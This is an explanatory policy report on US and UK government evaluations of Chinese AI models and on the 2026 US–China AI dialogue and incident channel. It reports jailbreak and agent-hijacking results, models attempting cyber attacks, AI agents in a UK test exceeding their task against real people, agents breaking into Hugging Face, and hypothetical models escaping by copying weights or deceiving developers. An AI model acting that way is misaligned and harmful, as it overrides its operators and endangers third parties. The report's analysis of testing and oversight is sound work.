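CAISI's best-known work on China began with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* in September 2025. It then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI (CAISI (2025)), and DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI (2026)). In July 2026 it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and, with its British counterpart, UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). All these Chinese models were open-weight (anyone could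 download them) or about to be.

| Model and date of results | Capability tests | Main capability finding | Finding on safeguards or content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | 19 benchmarks in all, with four American models for comparison | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, American models with 8% |
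| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | 8 benchmarks | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind American ones | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 9 benchmarks | About eight months behind | Not part of the published results |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 9 benchmarks | Similar to an American model from December 2025 | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused to develop attacks as an agent |
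| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 benchmark and a simulated network attack | Reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models | Did not refuse to attempt attacks |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The first evaluation also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords.

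To combine many benchmarks into one score, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts the models' abilities to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time.

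In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with American ones released about two months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any scores, which made it harder to pick those that favoured American models. It also ran the model on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check its set-up. Two of its nine benchmarks were not fully public, which keeps developers from training on the questions but also prevents Chinese scientists from checking them.

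British results are some evidence that CAISI did not exaggerate the gap. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the cyber skills of a model released four months earlier. The two institutes work closely together, so their agreement is less convincing than agreement between CAISI and CAICT would be.

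### Can a test of a rival's model make everyone safer?

Lutnick introduced the first DeepSeek results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But the results are also useful outside the United States, because the evaluation measured how easily an attacker can hijack an agent built on DeepSeek. Companies in any country that build such agents need this information, and DeepSeek could use it to repair its model. The evaluation also measured how often the model repeats party narratives, which gives users some information about political control but has little to do with catastrophic risk.

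CAISI also published findings that favoured Chinese developers. In September 2025 it had reported that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also assessed GLM-5.2 as probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. The technical staff appear to have worked more neutrally than the secretary's remarks suggest.

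DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai do not seem to have replied publicly in any detail to these evaluations. GLM-5.2's better resistance to hijacking might mean that Chinese developers had learned from the earlier results, but Z.ai published no figures of its own on hijacking or safeguards, so there is no evidence of a link.

Kimi K3 is a clearer test of whether such warnings change what a developer does. CAISI and its British counterpart published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks, and that in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Moonshot released the weights anyway, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. It may have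 distrusted the testers, but it also had reason to see little added danger, because four publicly released models had already completed the same attack. Those models were closed, however, so their developers can still add safeguards or cut off a user.

Public tests can also make a developer less willing to admit a flaw. In November 2026, a joint report from two House committees compared Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great public expense (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A Chinese company that confirms a weakness in its model would strengthen the case for excluding it from the American market. CAISI could make cooperation easier by notifying the developer privately and allowing time for repairs before publishing, as security researchers often do with software flaws. With an open-weight model,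 CAISI would have to give that notice before the model is released, because nobody can recall copies people have already downloaded.

### Did the new framing save the institutes or compromise them?

Supporters of the change say it kept the testers at work. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the American centre "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. That support was not certain, since Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 and Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit the next month that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. An American body with "safety" in its name might well have lost its funding or staff, though nobody can know this.

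The new mandates also brought the testers closer to people with classified knowledge. CAISI works with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies on test methods, although the evaluations it leads are unclassified. American developers let it test models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with some safeguards switched off so that it could measure their full abilities. But Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's institute, said security had been its focus "from the start", so its new name may have had little to do with its access.

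Critics see a change of purpose. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, argued that the American renaming put innovation, speed and competitiveness ahead of long-term risk. In Britain, the AI Now Institute (2025), in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), who both work at AI Now, argue more broadly in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race lets AI developers set their own, looser limits on risk. Engineers who design nuclear plants or weapons have to meet limits that society has accepted. Khlaaf and Myers West say that replacing those limits could leave American forces with unreliable systems.

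Their argument is mainly about military safety and barely addresses whether China would trust an American tester. CAISI's place in government is a more direct problem. It belongs to the Commerce Department and regularly works with BIS, which writes the export controls on chips. A Chinese developer that gave CAISI early access to a model would have to assume that BIS might learn from the results. This problem existed before 2025, because the old institute belonged to the same department, but CAISI's duty to assess "adversary" systems makes it much harder to reassure anyone in Beijing.

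The network ran no joint tests with China under its old name, so the new framing had little joint work to displace. The economic framing makes joint work easier than closing the American institute would have, because the United States keeps experts who could compare methods with CAICT. But those experts are probably less credible to China than they would be if the institute had kept its old mandate and its funding.

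### What the institutes could share with a rival

Canada's institute has suggested that evaluators decide what to share based on who will receive it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. The public should learn a test's purpose, method, settings and uncertainty. Trusted bodies could see more sensitive material under controls, and the developer may need the full details of a flaw to fix it. The post gives members of the network as its example of trusted government institutions, so CAICT would get only what the public gets unless governments agree otherwise.

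| Material | Cost of sharing it with a rival | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods and report formats | Low | The network already publishes them |
| Results on models anyone can download | Low | The rival can run the same tests |
| Thresholds for concern | Low to moderate | They reveal what a government fears, but not how to do it |
| Results on unreleased models | High | They show how far ahead a developer is and where its model is weak |
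| Dangerous questions and working jailbreaks | High | They could help an attacker, or let a developer train on the test |

Methods are the easiest thing to share first, and the exchange of "best practices" that Bessent expected before the Shenzhen meeting could begin with them. Many are already public, including the network's advice on how to draw out a model's best performance, but a direct exchange would also let evaluators find errors together. CAISI and CAICT could each test the same downloadable model on a public benchmark, then compare code and logs as the three institutes did in 2024, without revealing anything about a secret model.

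They would need to do this before they agreed on thresholds. Suppose two governments had promised to warn each other about any model that scored above 95% on a test. Based on the first results from the 2024 exercise, the American institute would have sent a warning and Singapore would not have, although they had tested the same model. Small samples cause a similar problem. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A useful threshold would have to specify the number of attempts, the settings and how certain the result must be.

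For dangerous test questions, the Canadian post recommends that testers describe how they built and checked the set, perhaps with harmless invented examples, instead of sharing the questions. A rival could then judge whether the test was serious but could not repeat it. Results on unreleased models are harder to replace with a description. A government might at most say whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold, and the other side would have to trust the answer.

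American officials also have little to gain from exchanging test results with China, at least while Chinese developers keep publishing their best models. American testers can download those models and examine them without needing permission, whereas Chinese testers cannot do the same with the strongest American models, which are closed.

By contrast, both countries would gain from sharing safe ways to run tests. In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had gone well beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its work by 1 October.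 The institute published these changes for others to use. A Chinese laboratory that adopted them would be less likely to let an agent attack British or American computers during a test, and would learn very little about how to build a better model.

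## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026 and its incident channel

American and Chinese evaluators can hardly compare test methods unless their governments allow it. Before 2026 the two governments had held only one official meeting devoted to AI, between security and foreign-policy officials in Geneva in May 2024. In 2026 they resumed talks through their trade negotiators, and in September they agreed to set up an incident channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

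### One meeting in Geneva

When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, they agreed to hold the talks that took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese one. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Each government published its own account afterwards. They issued no joint text and set no date for another meeting.

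In August 2024, after Jake Sullivan visited Beijing, China still expected a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". In November, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden left office two months later, and the second round never took place.

The change of president is the simplest explanation, especially since the tariffs of early 2025 damaged relations. But the Geneva meeting had also left the two sides no unfinished task that required another meeting. China's diplomats also used a meeting on AI safety to complain about chip controls, which the Americans had not come to negotiate. Putting security officials in charge cannot have been the whole problem, because the same administration reached the agreement on nuclear weapons.

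### From Beijing to New York

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. But Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the leaders discussed the idea without formalizing it. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that the two governments described the summit as a whole differently, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine.

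Bessent announced the American plan on television soon afterwards. Semafor reported that he wanted the two countries to develop best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists. Both governments would be safer if they succeeded. But Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download, so strict rules would require more of China than of the United States.

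In July a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in made calls for independent safety tests and common standards more urgent. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on 21 July that the US and Chinese governments were planning a dialogue on AI.

The first detailed proposal came on 20 September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade talks, in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Bessent compared AI to other cross-border activities and said the two leading AI powers should move from "opaque to more transparency". He also said the dialogue now existed and might meet again in two months.

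China confirmed much less. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussion as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, and ABC News noted that the agency gave no specifics about AI. The incident channel was therefore an American proposal at this stage.

### Did September produce an agreement?

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. In *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Mills (2026) quoted US trade representative Jamieson Greer as saying there were "no specific new AI developments".

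Late that night the White House released a list of outcomes that included the channel, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China published its own list the next day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, match closely but not completely:

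| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The incident channel | Agreed to establish it | Agree to establish it |

Both governments agreed to create a channel but had not yet created one. They published separate lists and no signed text. The sources disagree mostly because people wrote or spoke at different times and differed on whether a promise to set something up counts as an agreement.

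The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's list uses "AI" throughout. The difference could matter later, because an official could read "SI incidents" as covering only the most advanced systems and "AI incidents" as covering any AI system. Indonesia and the United States had a similar argument over whether "public health information" included viruses.

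### November and the Miami summit

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a syndicated report. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", though this was not a joint commitment.

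Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The main AI result was an understanding on military decisions, which Bessent described in two ways in one interview reported by AsiaOne. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone that picks its own targets, but the second might not. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

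AsiaOne's report of the interview mentions neither testing practices nor the incident channel. It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the exchange the two governments had promised for November. By early December there seemed to be no public announcement that the channel was open or of who would run it.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their tariff truce lasts until 10 January 2027, so they will probably have to decide there whether to extend it. If the truce collapsed and the AI talks continued, that would be the best evidence so far that the two governments can keep AI safety separate from trade.

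### Why trade officials run the talks

Bessent is the clearest advocate of economic security in the American cabinet. His June speech on "economic statecraft" dealt mainly with secure supply chains, fair trade and the strength of the dollar (Revell, *Bessent lays out 5 principles guiding Trump admin's approach to economic statecraft*, 2026). In November he presented the AI dialogue together with the new boards for trade and investment (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026).

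But he argued for the incident channel in terms of "common goals and common threats", not economic security. That is closer to treating AI as a common hazard. An economic ministry is running the talks, and it describes them partly in the language of shared risk. Any effect the talks have could come from the ministry's regular contact with China, from this language, or from both.

Regular contact probably helped. Bessent and He were already preparing a presidential visit, so they could add the channel to their existing talks. China could also raise its complaints in other talks. Earlier reporting indicated that Bessent's proposal did not include chip controls. In early November, Greer and He spoke by video about farm purchases, rare earths and other minerals, and China raised its concerns about American restrictions on that call, according to *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more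 balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026). In Geneva, Chinese diplomats had raised such concerns in the AI meeting itself.

Because the talks exclude chips, China gets no relief from the controls in exchange for discussing safety, and the two sides have put off the disputes that most affect AI. Asia Times had expected intellectual property to be near the top of the September agenda, but none of the eight items on China's list mentions copying, chips or export controls. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that the two governments could take up sensitive subjects such as copying and AI weapons once they trusted each other more.

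The Treasury is an awkward recipient for incident reports. It administers American financial sanctions and leads the committee that screens foreign investment, and the Commerce Department credited it with directing the November chip rule. A Chinese company that had lost control of a model would have reason to fear that a warning to the Treasury would later become evidence against it. To reduce this fear, China could ask for a promise that neither side will use incident reports in sanctions or trade cases. The United States would probably find it hard to promise this for reports that reveal a crime.

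Trade officials also lack the skills to judge a technical warning. Someone at the Treasury would have to ask CAISI or an intelligence agency what the warning meant, and He's staff would have to ask China's internet regulator or its industry ministry. These conversations would take time, and neither government has said whom its negotiators would call.

### The accusations of September and the chip rule of November

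American officials pressed the economic-security framing harder twice in the autumn of 2026. If that framing crowds out joint work, the talks should have weakened each time.

On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models. By the next day Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). China threatened countermeasures, but He still discussed AI with Bessent 12 days after the accusations. Both governments announced the incident channel within another week. In 2014, by contrast, China walked out of a cyber dialogue after the United States charged five Chinese officers.

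This counts against a strong version of the crowding-out claim, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The plan for talks predated the accusations by at least seven weeks. Xi was also about to make a state visit, which neither president wanted to spoil, whereas no such visit was close in May 2014. Even if the accusations did not stop the two sides from meeting, they may have limited what the two sides could discuss.

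The chip rule was an even closer test, since the Commerce Department issued it three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They still met and reached the understanding on military decisions. Bessent said this had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, apparently seeing no conflict, he called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

The two governments have announced neither the exchange of testing practices nor the working channel they promised in September. The chip rule could have caused the delay, but so could ordinary slowness. The 2015 hotline took more than a year to set up, and by early December only ten weeks had passed since the September summit.

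Officials treated AI as economic security both before and after each episode, so neither cleanly tests the effect of that framing. At most, the episodes show that more of the same framing did not end the talks, and they cannot show what would have happened under a different framing.

The 2024 Geneva talks, which security officials led, had a worse outcome than the 2026 dialogue. But between 2024 and 2026 the United States also changed presidents, the two countries agreed to a tariff truce, and AI became much more capable. Any of these changes could have made talks easier or more urgent.

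The September 2026 summit offers a better comparison. The Chinese and American armed forces also agreed there to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The military and AI channels were therefore at about the same stage, promised but without published terms. If economic officials were much better at this kind of work than military ones, the AI channel would probably have been further ahead. However, the armed forces had older contacts to build on, which may have helped them keep up.

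So far the talks have also tested only the kinds of joint work that require the smallest concessions. A promise to set up a telephone line gives away no secrets, so even officials who worry a lot about relative gains can accept it.

### How a warning would travel

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz had noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would qualify. The two governments can borrow parts of the design from nuclear agreements.

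In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of one recognisable kind of event, an accidental or unexplained incident that could set off a nuclear weapon. Bessent's threshold, an incident that could affect national security, is much vaguer. Officials could make it more precise by listing events, such as a model copying itself onto outside computers or an AI agent attacking a power grid without instructions.

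A simple model shows why an agreed threshold matters. Let p be the chance that an incident reaches the other country. Let c be the cost to a government of giving a warning, in lost secrets and embarrassment. If the incident does cross the border, an early warning saves the sender S, for example because the other side does not mistake an accident for an attack. It saves the receiver R. A government that thinks only of itself gives a warning when:

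pS > c

The two countries together do best if it gives a warning whenever:

p(S + R) > c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 20, R is 80 and c is 5. The selfish government stays silent until the chance is above 25%, although the two countries together would gain from a warning whenever it is above 5%. An agreed rule is useful for incidents where the chance is between 5% and 25%.

The economic-security framing plausibly raises c, because a warning could cost a national company sales or invite sanctions. If c rises to 10, the government waits to warn until p is above 50%. An agreed rule would be hard to enforce in either case, since the receiver usually doesn't know p and can't tell whether a month without warnings had no incidents or a hidden one.

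**Contact points.** The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 connected leaders. In 1987 the superpowers added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed around the clock and exchange both routine and urgent notices. Routine messages confirm that the line works and help the two staffs learn each other's habits. An AI incident channel would also need a way to verify who is calling, since anyone with a good voice-cloning program could impersonate an official.

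**Contents.** The United States and China both belong to the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments wrote after the Chernobyl disaster. It lists what a country must report, including the time and place of the accident, its known or assumed cause, and the nature of the radioactive release. An equivalent AI report could give:

- when the incident began and whether the system is still running;
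- what it is doing and which kinds of computers it can reach;
- how to recognise it on a network, and how to block it;
- whether the government thinks it was an accident.

A report sent through the incident channel would leave out the model's weights and how the developer trained it. The most sensitive part would be the description of how the model breaks into computers, because it may also help someone do the same. The sender could share a signature for detecting the malicious code without sharing the code itself.

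The receiver of a warning should at least confirm that it has the message and say whether it sees the same activity. The two sides would then need a way to ask questions, agree on what to tell the public and declare the incident over. If the receiver has no duty to reply, the sender may learn nothing from giving a warning and may not send another.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that named contacts, classes of incident and emergency procedures would help the two sides clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Lim and Kok point out that the plan leaves out companies. Companies would often be the first to notice that something had gone wrong, but nothing in the September texts connects them to the incident channel.

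### What would each government know?

A government can pass on only what it learns, and domestic reporting rules differ a good deal:

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the riskiest general-purpose models | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The European Commission's AI Office |
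| California's SB 53 | Mainly deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, and catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules of 2025 | Large network failures, attacks and data leaks, whether or not AI caused them | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Regulators, and police for critical infrastructure |
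| OECD common reporting format | Any AI incident, described under 29 criteria | None, because it is voluntary | Whoever adopts it |

Suppose a model copies its weights from an American company's data centre to computers abroad, and nobody is hurt. A developer that had signed the EU's voluntary code would report the escape within five days. California's SB 53 covers stolen or copied weights only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the model used an existing security gap without deceiving its developer, the company might not have to report the escape to California at all, and the EU could learn of it before the US government did.

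The US seems to have no general requirement to report AI incidents to the federal government. A 2022 law provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but it is aimed at victims, who may not know that an AI system was responsible. California's law allows but does not require the state to pass reports to the federal government. The June 2026 scheme for early access to models is voluntary and covers the period before release. The US government therefore relies on slow and partial domestic reports, even though it has proposed a fast international channel.

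China's deadlines are much shorter, but its rules depend on how much damage an incident does. A model that had escaped but not yet caused damage might fall below the threshold. A separate 2023 rule requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content, including political content, but this has little to do with catastrophic risk. Short deadlines also work only if people are willing to pass on bad news. At the start of the COVID-19 outbreak, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues.

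The OECD format could help the two governments describe incidents in the same terms. China is not an OECD member, but it could still use the same fields, and sharing a blank form would not reveal any secrets. Near misses are the most obvious gap in all these rules. They are the most useful events for learning how to prevent worse ones, but companies have the least reason to admit them.

### How each side reads the talks

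China treats the dialogue as useful but secondary. On 28 September its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Asia Times reported that some Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing the race, and that they pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. Fudan CGAIG (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

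The Trump administration rejects the global rules that China says it wants. In September 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed any centralised international control of AI. A year later, as Mills reported, Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. The incident channel fits both positions because it requires no new rules for companies and gives no power to an international body. That helps explain why the two governments could agree on it and why it does so little to prevent incidents.

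Some of the Americans most worried about AI safety also worry about China. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown to improve safety and warned in the same essay that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Semafor reported that even supporters of a channel were wary of trusting China, while opponents thought a dialogue could backfire. It also reported that the division did not follow party lines.

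Chen said that China sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem, though he still expected cooperation on some common interests. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thought the alert system was easily achievable but doubted that it would reduce competition, because companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage. Sun argues that an alert system doesn't require trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. That is persuasive for warnings the receiver can check for itself, such as one about malicious code already on its networks. It is less persuasive for a report that a laboratory has a dangerous model under control, because the receiver has to take the sender's word for it.

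The sceptics' best evidence is the record of earlier hotlines. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China refused a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Neither government is known to have used the 2015 cyber hotline in a real incident. The Washington–Moscow line did better. Soviet leaders used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, and the two governments exchanged messages about what their forces were doing.

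In 1999 and 2023, American officials called and Chinese officials did not answer, probably because Chinese leaders were angry or had not yet decided what to say. A staffed line with an agreed form could help with the second problem. But an AI channel also requires the country that had the accident to call first, possibly before anyone else has noticed.
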